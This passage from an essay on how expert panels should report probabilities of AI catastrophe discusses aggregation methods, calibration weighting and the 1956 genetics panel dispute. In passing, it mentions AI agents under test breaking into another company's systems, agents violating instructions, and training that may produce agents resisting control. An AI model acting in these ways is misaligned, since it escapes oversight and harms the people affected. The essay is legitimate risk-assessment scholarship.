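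The deepest difference is that radiation's effects on the body stay the same, while AI systems change every year. An X-ray breaks DNA today as it did in 1958, so epidemiologists can follow the same survivors for decades, revise their estimates, and apply the results to someone exposed tomorrow. What researchers learn about one generation of AI systems may not hold for the next. When the tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, the systems that its participants had in mind in 2022 will be long out of use. Forecasts can also alter what they forecast, as when worried participants in the 2023 debate lowered their estimates because politicians had begun to worry too.

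## Whether a panel should publish probabilities at all

The UN panel has not published a probability of an AI catastrophe. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act. A government can't tell from either statement how large the risk is. A risk can grow a thousandfold, from one in a billion to one in a million, and still be too small for most finance ministries to act on.

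In its September brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explained why it gave no probabilities. It said that some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible, that others dismiss both as highly unlikely, and that "[n]o reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available" (quoted in Tucker and colleagues). On its page about the brief, the panel adds that stopping the agents in the Hugging Face incident does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

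But the panel does publish experts' numbers on another uncertain subject. It lists macroeconomics and productivity among the areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", yet it gives the medians from a large expert elicitation on productivity growth. The same list includes the misuse of biological and chemical technology by private actors. The panel calls the extent of that risk poorly understood and gives no figure for it.

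Uncertainty alone therefore can't be the panel's test for leaving a number out. The panel could defend treating productivity differently, because productivity has decades of official statistics behind it and economists will be able to check the forecasts after 2030. But the panel doesn't give that reason in the July report, so a suspicious reader could conclude that it publishes only the numbers nobody will dispute.

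The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar gap. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that a clear understanding of AI risks will let institutions act "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". For this edition they added scenarios and forecasts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute. Yet their executive summary calls it plausible that AI progress will slow, continue or accelerate dramatically by 2030, without saying which is most likely. They also caution that experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the UK parliament's upper house, likewise says that experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control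 will become a significant risk.

### The case against numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against these probabilities in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a government should not base a costly policy on a probability unless it can see how the number is justified, and that the usual justifications are missing for these estimates. They do not claim that the risk is zero.

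A probability can be based on a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident by counting accidents among similar drivers, but nobody has a record of other civilisations that built advanced AI. Forecasters can borrow a class, such as the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived, but their estimate then depends largely on which class they choose.

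The best reply comes from engineering, where analysts estimate the chance of rare accidents by combining the failure rates of individual parts. In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, although there had been very few accidents to count. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after operators misread a small coolant leak. The study had identified small leaks and operator error as major dangers. Its breakdown of the risk was useful even though its overall figure was not, so this case supports publishing the breakdown of an estimate more than the overall figure.

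A probability can also rest on a tested theory. A poker player can calculate the odds of a flush without having played a hand, because the rules fix them. AI has no such rules. Some writers divide a catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities of each, but those probabilities are judgments. Radiation scientists also rely on a model they have not proved at low doses, but they have measured its slope at high doses. AI researchers treat the method for assessing AI risk as unfinished, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk among the subjects that need more research.

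Without cases or a theory, a probability is somebody's opinion, and an opinion can still earn trust if its owner has been right before. For rare events this is nearly impossible to check. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it does not). If no catastrophe occurs, the scores are:

forecast of 0.1%: 0.001² = 0.000001

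forecast of 5%: 0.05² = 0.0025

The two forecasts differ by a factor of 50, yet both score almost perfectly. By comparison, a 50% forecast for a coin toss scores 0.25. An evaluator has at most one occasion on which to test a forecast of human extinction, but would need about 300 comparable occasions without the event to show that a 1% forecast is too high. A true 1% risk has only a 5% chance of producing a run that long.

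As forecasters point out, people can build a track record on short-term questions. But in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on those questions was almost unrelated to their beliefs about extinction.

These points show only that the estimates are poor. A panel could accept them all and still publish the estimates with a warning. The case against publishing also needs the premise that a panel's name makes poor estimates look reliable.

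*How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that policymakers worldwide use the panel's assessment as a reference point and will copy its blind spots into their policies. Salvaggio is writing about the panel's definition of AI, but the argument may apply even more to probabilities, because a percentage is much easier to copy than a definition.

A number's meaning can also change between a footnote and the main text. A footnote to the July report gives 1.2% as the economists' median forecast for total productivity growth, but the main text gives it as AI's contribution to that growth. Productivity would presumably have grown somewhat without AI, so these are different claims. If 40 experts and their editors can change a figure's meaning within a page of its source, a minister's speechwriter will distort "5% chance of catastrophe" more.

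Experimental evidence suggests that stating probabilities as numbers does not make officials reckless. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017), national security professionals read descriptions of risky proposals, with the chances stated in either numbers or words. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support the risky action and more willing to wait for further information. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers magnified their overconfidence. If that holds for AI experts, using numbers is riskier when a panel polls its own members than when it shows ministers other people's figures.

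### The case for numbers

The usual argument for publishing is that every decision implies a probability anyway. Suppose that licensing AI developers costs C a year, that a catastrophe would cost L, and that licensing would prevent a share e of catastrophes. If p is the yearly chance of a catastrophe without licensing, the licences pay for themselves when

p × e × L > C, or p > C ÷ (e × L)

In a hypothetical case where licensing costs $1 billion a year and prevents one in ten catastrophes, each causing a $10 trillion loss, it breaks even if the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year. A government that refuses to license is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if no one in the cabinet has named a figure. An explicit estimate would let other people check that assumption.

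The formula also shows that an outsider can't infer the probability from the decision, which makes the argument weaker than it looks. A government could accept that the risk is 1% and still refuse because it thinks licences would prevent only one catastrophe in a thousand.

Many decisions also rest on grounds other than probability estimates. Tucker and colleagues argue that liability for corporate misbehaviour already justifies action, without any contested claim about catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies did so without an estimate of how likely an attack was.

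Narayanan and Kapoor take the same position. In the 2024 essay they recommended policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones, and in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they proposed making society more resilient as the main way to act under this uncertainty. They are surely right about measures that impose little burden, such as incident reporting. Their answer works less well for measures that are justified only if the risk is high, such as halting the training of larger models. They oppose such restrictions and someone who puts the risk at 20% would not, so the two sides are disagreeing about the probability, even if one of them declines to state it.

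Supporters of publishing probabilities also point out that numbers enter the debate even if the panel gives none. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that "even a five percent probability" of the worst case should make the risk a security priority. A minister who finds that persuasive needs to know whether the risk is above or below 5%, and a panel that publishes no probabilities can't help. *'Warning shots' for AI*, from 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity that ranks loss of control as the world's most pressing problem, says a global catastrophe could come within 1 to 10 years.

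People at the panel's own launch also filled the gap. According to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026), co-chair Maria Ressa said that risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high". That is a judgment of size, because a risk can be too high only relative to an acceptable level. Le Poidevin told Reuters readers that there were "no guarantees" that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, which is consistent with a risk of one in a billion or one in two. The panel had used nearly the same words in the report's summary about a smaller matter, whether AI agents will violate their instructions.

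A published figure might not have prevented any of this. Official projections of the Chernobyl death toll did not stop Yablokov from publishing a far higher estimate, and could only give journalists something to compare it with.

Another argument for publishing probabilities is that numbers carry information that vaguer statements lose. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded hundreds of thousands of forecasts from a geopolitical tournament into a few broad categories, like those that intelligence analysts use. This made the forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. A panel that calls an outcome "plausible" also can't be proved wrong, so nobody can learn from its errors. But the tournament's questions had answers within months or a few years, and the forecasters received scores as they went. Being able to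 tell 20% from 30% under those conditions does not show that anyone can tell 0.1% from 1% for an event without precedent.

### Whether numerical uncertainty costs trust

Panels often fear that readers will stop believing them if they admit how little they know. The main test of that fear is *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports five experiments with 5,780 people. Participants read a figure on a subject such as unemployment, migration or global warming. Some saw the figure alone, some with a numerical range, and some with a sentence saying that the true value could be somewhat higher or lower. One experiment ran in a news article on the BBC's website.

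Readers noticed the uncertainty whether it was expressed as a numerical range or in words. The range lowered their trust in the figure only slightly and had little effect on their trust in its source. The verbal statement lowered trust more. This is a reason for a panel to write "between 2% and 10%" rather than "the estimate is uncertain".

Later experiments support openness. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that gave risks, benefits and uncertainties. British readers trusted both kinds of message equally on COVID-19 vaccines and trusted the balanced one more on nuclear power. The difference was clearest among people who began with negative or neutral views, as many of an AI panel's readers do.

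Readers do trust information less when they learn that the evidence behind it is weak. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about how well eye protection prevents infection. People told that the evidence was low quality trusted the information less and thought eye protection less effective. People told nothing about the quality of the evidence reacted much like those told it was high.

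That last result matters most for AI. A panel that prints "5%" without comment can expect readers to treat the figure as reliable, so it has to put the low-confidence label beside the number. The label should reduce trust somewhat, because the aim is for readers to trust the figure as much as it deserves.

None of these experiments closely matches the panel's problem, because most concerned measured quantities with a range around a central value. *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019) comes closer. Americans who read a forecast of sea-level rise trusted the scientists more when the forecast included both a best and a worst case. The gain disappeared when the scientists added that nobody could quantify the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable. An honest panel would have to make a similar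 admission about nearly every extreme AI risk.

Reporting disagreement among scientists damages trust more than reporting imprecision does. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that ranges and error margins usually had neutral or positive effects on readers, while reports of conflict among scientists often had negative ones. The panel reports such a conflict when it says that some experts find extinction plausible and others dismiss it. Replacing that sentence with probabilities would not remove the conflict, but it might show readers what the experts disagree about.

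### Between silence and a single figure

A panel can report outside estimates without adopting them. The UN panel already does this for productivity, and Bengio and colleagues do it with the OECD's scenarios and the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts. The practice fits the UN panel's mandate, and its 40 members don't have to agree on a figure. The panel still isn't neutral, because someone has to choose which estimates to include. A report that cited only the 2022 superforecasters would leave a very different impression from one that cited only the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The UN panel also wrote that the productivity elicitation "anchors" the median, which is a stronger word than "reports". A panel can avoid adopting outside estimates only if it prints several of them and states the outcome, the period and who gave the estimate for each.

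The panel could instead publish bounds, saying that the risk is probably above one value and below another, which requires less evidence than a single estimate. The historical record is almost no help in setting them. Four years without a catastrophe since ChatGPT's release exclude, at the usual 95% level, only a yearly risk above about 53%, since (1 − 0.53)⁴ ≈ 0.05. Tighter bounds have to come from judgment. They are useful when the whole range falls on one side of the threshold for a decision. In the licensing example, where the break-even point is 0.1%, a range of 0.2% to 10% a year is enough to justify the licences. But a minister who acts only above 5% could not use the same range to decide, because it includes values on both sides of that threshold.

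Wide ranges also let people favor the part that suits their views. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory et al., 2017) found that people's motives and worldviews affected which part of a numerical range they considered most likely. Making the correct interpretation clear reduced the effect. A panel that publishes a range should therefore also state whether it considers the middle more likely than the ends, or has no view.

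Conditional estimates give more information than either. In the productivity elicitation, the researchers split the spread of forecasts into two parts, the spread between scenarios and the spread among experts within each scenario. The value of doing this is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose experts A and B each estimate the chance of a catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress:

| | A, slow | A, rapid | B, slow | B, rapid |
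|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1% | 3% | 9% | 11% |
| Case 2 | 1% | 9% | 3% | 11% |

Both cases contain the same four numbers, with an average of 6% and a variance of 17 (in squared percentage points), so publishing only the average would not show which case applies. In case 1, the scenario averages are 5% and 7%. The difference between them accounts for 1 of the 17, so 94% of the variance lies within scenarios. In case 2, the averages are 2% and 10%, and only 6% of the variance lies within scenarios. A government in case 2 should watch how fast AI improves, because that would settle most of the dispute. In case 1 it would learn little from watching, and should ask why A and B expect such different results from the same technology.

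The panel reports that the situation for productivity resembles case 1. The 2023 debate between sceptics and worried experts suggests that the same is true for catastrophe, since both groups expected powerful AI by 2100 but their estimates of the risk still differed by a factor of more than 100.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has already outlined another set of conditions in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for its September brief. In it, Yoshua Bengio names three things that could together lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Experts could estimate the probability of each one separately for the next generation of agents. As with the Reactor Safety Study, the separate estimates might prove more useful than the combined one. Companies control the environment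 directly, for instance, so if experts estimated that most of the danger lies there, a regulator would know where to start.

The remaining option is to give probabilities only for nearer events that people can check. The panel could publish outside forecasts of whether AI agents under test will again break into another company's systems before its next annual report, and score them in that report. This would answer the complaint about track records for at least some questions, but it would need better data than anyone has now. The panel says on its page about the September brief that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, so a correct forecast could look wrong because a company did not disclose an incident. A good score on break-ins would also not necessarily be a reason to trust the same forecasters about extinction.

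## Combining experts' estimates without hiding their spread

A panel that asks its own members for estimates has to decide what to print when the answers differ. The US National Academy of Sciences faced this decision in 1956 with a panel of geneticists, part of a study of atomic radiation that preceded the BEIR committees. Warren Weaver, the mathematician who chaired the panel, asked the members to estimate separately how many new mutations people in the United States would pass on to the next generation if everyone received 10 roentgens to the reproductive organs (roughly 100 mSv). Weaver hoped the answers would be close, because the public would then have more confidence in the panel's advice.

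### What the genetics panel published

Nine of the panel's twelve geneticists sent in estimates, and three declined. One of the three, James Neel, who studied human heredity, thought the science was so uncertain that giving a number would violate his duty to society.

The panel's report came out in June 1956 and described the estimates of six geneticists. Four of the six best estimates were very close to 5 million mutations, and the other two were within a factor of two of that figure. Each geneticist had also given a minimum and a maximum, typically a tenth of the best estimate and ten times it. The panel did not mention the other three sets of figures.

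The historian and philosopher of biology John Beatty studied the panel's deliberations in *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006). According to Dellsén's summary in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, Beatty found that the panel announced a consensus on the main questions but withheld how much its members disagreed about the size of the uncertainty and the right way to calculate the results, apparently to protect its authority.

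Beatty, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement*, writes that experts who contest each other's knowledge in public may lead people to ask whether any of them knows enough. Experts with a good track record can point to it, but for experts without one, playing down their disagreements "might be crucial to gaining the public's confidence". Nobody has a track record on AI catastrophes, so an AI panel would also be tempted to play down its disagreements.

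According to *Of Epistemes and Insects*, James Crow, who collated the estimates for the panel, recalled in 1987 that its members had disagreed mainly about what to count. In Crow's account, Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations, reasoned that every harmful mutation eventually leaves the population through an early death or a failure to have children. On that view, the number of mutations measures the total harm. Many of his colleagues thought it misleading to equate human welfare with reproductive success.

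The panel compromised by printing both measures. In addition to the figure of 5 million mutations, it estimated that 10 roentgens would cause about 50,000 visible inherited defects in the first generation, rising eventually to 500,000 per generation if the exposure continued. It also admitted that some geneticists did not find the count of mutations meaningful. Readers could see that the members disagreed about how to measure harm, but not how many had refused to estimate it or how far apart the full set of estimates was.

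### The charge of misconduct

Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts, found the nine sets of estimates in the archives and concluded that the panel had falsified its record. *LNTgate* (Calabrese, 2017) alleges that Crow dropped the three lowest sets without authority. In March 1956 Crow had warned Weaver that the limits were so wide that readers would "not have any confidence in them at all". Calabrese also says that the remaining six estimates spanned a factor of 750, while the panel reported a factor of 100, and that the members voted to keep the underlying work to themselves.

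The gap between 100 and 750 may be smaller than it looks, because the panel's factor of 100 described the width of each geneticist's own range. If the two outlying geneticists had best estimates of 2.5 million and 10 million, their ranges together would run from 250,000 to 100 million, a factor of 400. A careful reader could have worked this out from the published report, but few would have tried.

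The physicist Jan Beyea rejects the charge in *Lessons to be learned from a contentious challenge to mainstream radiobiological science*. Beyea found that the panel had suppressed no calculations, that the evidence available at the time overwhelmingly favoured a linear model for genetic damage, and that Calabrese's claims of bias came from misreading the texts. The journal *Science*, which had printed the panel's report, refused to retract it in August 2015. Its editor, Marcia McNutt, gave five reasons, which Atomic Insights' *Calabrese details reasons he is not satisfied with Science Magazine’s “final” answer* (2015) gives only in Calabrese's paraphrase. Two were that nobody could now establish how trustworthy the report was, since its authors were dead and the records poor, and that many of the complaints concerned the quality of the science rather than its integrity. The National Association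 of Scholars' *Concerns about National Academy of Sciences and Scientific Dissent* objects that McNutt decided without reviewing the detailed evidence.

Calabrese has a stake in this history because he supports hormesis, the theory that low doses are beneficial. He discloses that the US Air Force and the ExxonMobil Foundation have funded his research on dose and response, though not this paper. But Beatty had described the masking of disagreement a decade earlier, without alleging fraud. The evidence supports the milder conclusion that the panel made its members appear to agree more than they did. Fraud would require an intent to deceive, which is hard to reconcile with the panel's statement in its report that the estimates satisfied no geneticist, since "[t]oo much has to be assumed".

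Beyea (2016) points out in *The linear no-threshold theory* that scientists now fit the linear model to cancers among bomb survivors and radiation workers. Those data don't depend on the 1956 panel, so people who make the larger claim that today's radiation rules rest on this episode are confusing the model's history with the evidence for it.

The panel lost control of its wording as well as its numbers. *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I* (Calabrese and Giordano, 2022) includes letters from 1960 in which four panel members said they had never approved the popular version of the report, which went to every public library in the country. An editor at *Scientific American* had written that version, and Weaver had accepted it in a hurry. The members had written in the scientific version that "practically all" mutations with detectable effects were harmful, but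 the popular version stated that scientists believed such mutations to be "universally harmful". Muller, who had worried about mutations more than almost anyone, wrote that the sentence must have shocked the members.

### Three ways to average ten experts

Aggregation is any rule that turns several experts' estimates into one figure or one distribution. A panel can follow an aggregation rule with complete honesty and still hide most of what its members think. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance of some AI catastrophe as follows:

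0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 30%, 50%

The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by the number of experts:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n = 99.7% ÷ 10 ≈ 10%

The median is the middle value, or halfway between the two middle values if the number of experts is even. Here it is 1.5%, halfway between 1% and 2%.

The geometric mean of odds takes more work. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 10% becomes 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11. The rule multiplies the experts' odds together, takes the nth root, and turns the result back into a probability:

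O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where o = p ÷ (1 − p)

pooled probability = O ÷ (1 + O) ≈ 2.2%

A minister who acts on any risk above 5% would act if given the mean but not if given either of the other two figures, even though all three come from the same expert estimates.

The rules also respond differently when someone leaves experts out:

| Rule | All ten | Without the two highest | Without the two lowest |
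|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10% | 2.5% | 12.4% |
| Median | 1.5% | 1% | 3.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.2% | 0.9% | 4.5% |

The two highest estimates supply 80% of the mean, so the choice of whether to dismiss those two experts largely determines the result. Low estimates barely affect the mean, but they strongly affect the geometric mean of odds. If one of the experts at 0.1% said one in a million instead, the mean would stay at 10%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 2.2% to 1.1%. A single answer of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other nine experts answered, and seven participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament did answer zero.

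The median is barely affected by either kind of pressure, which is a good reason to use it when some experts may exaggerate to influence the result. But it is also barely affected by extreme estimates that may be right. If the two experts with the highest estimates raised them to 99% because they had seen something alarming in a laboratory, the median would still be 1.5%.

### What the experts have in common

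Each rule suits a different explanation of why the experts disagree. The mean gives the right probability if one of the ten is using the correct model and each is equally likely to be that expert. Deep uncertainty is close to this situation, so the mean is easier to defend for extreme risks than its sensitivity to outliers suggests. If one expert estimates 50%, the one-in-ten chance that this expert is right adds five percentage points to the risk, whatever the other nine estimate.

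The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if the experts all have roughly the same evidence but read it with different errors. It also handles new evidence consistently. If an incident leads every expert to triple their odds, the pooled odds triple too, which generally doesn't happen with the arithmetic mean of probabilities.

No simple average is right when experts hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two forecasters both start at 1%, and each then learns something that multiplies the odds by ten, which raises each estimate to 9.2%. If they read the same document, the right combined estimate is 9.2%. If they learned independent facts, the odds should rise a hundredfold, and the right combined estimate is about 50%. All three averages give 9.2% in both cases because they use only the estimates, not the evidence behind them.

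Forecasting researchers correct for this by "extremizing", which moves a pooled forecast further from a starting point, the probability a person should assign before seeing any evidence. In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested an extremizing formula on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and it beat several common ways of averaging. Their formula starts from 50%, which is reasonable for many yes-or-no questions about politics but odd for a catastrophe. With a typical strength of 1.5, it lowers the ten experts' pooled estimate from 2.2% to 0.3%. If the starting point is 1% instead, the same correction raises the estimate to 3.1%. This tenfold difference comes entirely from the choice of starting point.

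Experts who rely on the same evidence can also share its errors. Calabrese and Selby (2025) allege that most of the 1956 estimates relied on an early mouse experiment by William Russell, a member of the panel, and that Russell had left out data in a way that greatly exaggerated the risk. If they are right, averaging in estimates from more geneticists who relied on that experiment would not have reduced the error. Similarly, if AI experts all read the same few safety evaluations, their agreement could make a faulty evaluation look well supported.

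### Cooke's calibration questions

Averaging also gives careful and careless experts equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method of weighting experts by performance. The experts first answer calibration questions, often about ten, to which the analyst knows the answers but they do not. For example, a volcanologist might estimate past ash volumes that other researchers have measured but not yet published.

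For each question, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The true answer should have a 5% chance of falling below the low value, a 45% chance of falling between the low and middle values, a 45% chance of falling between the middle and high values, and a 5% chance of lying above the high one. The analyst then compares these expected shares (pᵢ) with the shares of true answers that actually fell in each interval (sᵢ):

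D = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

D is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With N questions, the analyst calculates this probability by comparing 2ND with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Two hypothetical experts, Anna and Ben, each answer ten questions. For Anna, one true answer falls below her low value, four fall in each of the two middle intervals, and one falls above her high value, so her score is 0.83. Ben is overconfident. The true answers split 3, 2, 2 and 3 across his intervals, so six of the ten lie outside ranges that should have held nine, and his score is 0.002. The method multiplies each score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, because anyone can be calibrated by giving uselessly wide ones. It gives no weight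 to experts who score below a cutoff. Narrowness usually varies much less than calibration, so Anna would have hundreds of times Ben's weight, unless he fell below the cutoff and had none.

The evidence for performance weighting is fairly good in its usual applications. *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviewed 33 professional studies and tested the weights on calibration questions that analysts had not used to set them. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 on a combined measure of calibration and narrowness. But the advantage came from narrower ranges, and on calibration alone, performance weighting did somewhat worse than equal weighting on the held-out questions. That trade-off may be acceptable in engineering, but a panel writing about catastrophe has more to lose from a range that is too narrow.

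Calibration questions should resemble the question that matters, which is harder to achieve for AI. A panel could ask experts to forecast benchmark scores, computing costs or the number of security incidents next year, but there is no set of past AI catastrophes to test them on. In the 2022 tournament, participants' skill on questions that resolved within three years was almost unrelated to their estimates of extinction risk.

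The questions a panel uses to set its weights would also affect its combined estimate. In that tournament, the experts did better than the superforecasters on AI benchmarks but not over all the questions. Using only AI benchmarks would therefore move the combined estimate towards the experts' 3%, while using every question would give more weight to the superforecasters' 0.4%. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who saw only the final percentage would not know that the panel had chosen between them.

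Performance weighting can also let very few experts determine the combined estimate. If only two of the ten experts passed the calibration test and were weighted equally, the result could be 1.5% (if their estimates were 1% and 2%) or 16% (if they were 2% and 30%). Until someone shows that experts who are well calibrated on ordinary questions are also well calibrated on extreme ones, a panel should use performance-weighted results to check the unweighted results, not as its headline.

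### What discussion does to the spread

The 1956 geneticists wrote their estimates alone, but they had already met for several days. Neel later recalled in a memoir, quoted by Atomic Insights, that Muller arrived with firm and carefully prepared views that greatly influenced the others. Sewall Wright, a quiet man and one of the founders of statistical genetics, was unhappy with Muller's certainty but did not press the point. When the panel met again in 1959, Wright asked Muller how he could be so sure, and Muller replied, "I just know, Sewall, I just know."

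Wright already had doubts in 1956, but they had little effect on the widely read report. Neel regretted that the 1960 report, which contained an essay by Wright, got far less attention.

Laboratory experiments show that even slight pressure can bring estimates together. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a rigged wheel of fortune spin before estimating what percentage of the UN's member states were African. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. This effect is called anchoring, and it means that people's estimates tend to stay near the first number they see. The wheel had this effect even though everyone knew it had nothing to do with Africa, and a number from a Nobel laureate at the start of a meeting is a much more persuasive anchor.

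In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as crime figures several times. When students saw other people's answers, their estimates converged and they grew more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. If the same happened on a panel, readers would mistake the narrow range and the members' confidence for signs of better evidence.

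Discussion can help, though. *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) found that group averages became more accurate when everyone had equal influence, because people with worse answers tended to revise more. When one person sat at the centre of the network, the group moved towards that person's answer whether it was good or bad. The 1956 panel, as Neel describes it, was closer to this centralised arrangement. All these experiments show how estimates move, but they used questions with known answers, so they cannot show which direction would be right for estimates of AI catastrophe.

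The usual remedy is to collect experts' estimates and reasons privately before and after the discussion, much as the Delphi study of AI risks did. A panel should keep the results of both rounds, because the second alone would not show how much the discussion narrowed the range.

Suppose the two experts with the highest estimates, out of the ten, lower them from 30% and 50% to 10% each. The median stays at 1.5%, but the mean falls from 10% to 4%. If they changed their estimates because a colleague showed them a safeguard that works, 4% is the better estimate. If they changed them because they were tired of being outnumbered, the panel has lost information and should trust the first round. The numbers are the same in both cases, so the panel has to ask experts why they changed their estimates.

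### What to print beside the summary

A panel that publishes one combined figure should print every estimate beside it, without names, and group them by the reasons behind them. For the ten experts, an invented version might look like this:

| Main reason | Estimates |
|---|---|
| AI systems will not become capable enough to cause a catastrophe | 0.1%, 1% |
| They will, but smaller disasters will lead governments to control them first | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% |
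| Safeguards will lag behind capabilities for some years | 5%, 10% |
| Current training methods tend to produce agents that resist control | 30%, 50% |

Two people gave 1% for different reasons. A sudden jump in what AI can do should worry the first but might not worry the second, who expected it. The second should worry if a government ignored a serious incident. If the panel had grouped the estimates by size, these two would have seemed to share a view. The table also makes the mean of 10% less impressive, since only one person holds that view.

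Crow's fear was that readers who saw the full range would lose all confidence in the panel. Dellsén argues that they should sometimes gain it. Experts who agree too easily will tend to agree on everything, so visible disagreement on some questions suggests that they need good evidence before they agree on others. With invented numbers, suppose a reader is 80% sure that a panel's consensus on some point is justified. The reader also thinks that a panel with justified agreements would show open disagreement elsewhere 60% of the time, and a panel that agrees too easily only 30% of the time. Seeing disagreement should then raise the reader's confidence:

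(0.8 × 0.6) ÷ (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 89%

This argument assumes a rational reader, but reports of conflict among scientists often reduce real readers' trust. The panel would therefore need to say plainly where its members agree as well as where they differ. If all ten experts thought companies should report serious incidents, for instance, their agreement would be more impressive because their estimates differ by a factor of 500.

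If estimates are anonymous, readers cannot check whether the member who gave 0.1% works for an AI company. Anonymity is still the better default for the estimates, because members who have to consider their employers and governments will answer more freely, and anyone who wants to dissent by name can do so separately. In a panel of 40 people with public careers, readers could identify a member from a distinctive argument, so the secretariat should paraphrase members' reasons and let each member check the wording.

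The panel should also choose its aggregation rule before it sees the answers, and state how many members gave no number. If 28 of 40 members answer, the other 12 may be the ones who think the question has no meaningful answer. Neel thought so in 1956 and refused to give an estimate. His panel published six estimates but did not mention his refusal, from which readers could have learned something about the state of the science that they could not learn from the estimates.

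## Reporting unlikely outcomes with extreme consequences

Panel members agree most easily on the middle of a range. Suppose four scientists are estimating how far the sea will rise by 2100. Three have models that give 40, 50 and 60 cm. The fourth suspects that an ice sheet could collapse in a way no model yet reproduces, which might raise the sea by 2 metres. All four can sign a statement that the models give 40 to 60 cm. Only the fourth wants to include the 2 metres, and she has no model to support it, so the drafters move it to a sentence below the table or drop it, even though no one has argued that it is impossible.

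Leaving processes out of an estimate removes the dangerous end of the range whenever those processes mostly make things worse. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) gives an example from the ozone layer, in a passage that Grist reprinted. From 1974, scientists projected ozone loss with models of reactions between gases. Nearly all the models left out reactions on the surfaces of particles, which most researchers had discounted. In 1985, researchers reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, and the omitted reactions turned out to explain it.

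The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) blames individual scientists' habit of caution, which he calls "scientific reticence", more than the drive for consensus. He argues that excessive caution about ice sheets could lock in future disasters. If he is right, polling a panel's members in private will not fully reveal the risk of extreme outcomes, because each member will already have understated it.

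### Sea-level rise in the IPCC's reports

The West Antarctic ice sheet contains enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. Most of it rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves around its edge hold it back. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned of a "threat of disaster" and added that nobody could tell whether the models were too optimistic or too pessimistic. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) traces how the IPCC handled such warnings. In its first three reports (1990, 1995 and 2001), the IPCC left rapid ice loss out of the projection tables and judged a large contribution to sea-level rise within a century unlikely.

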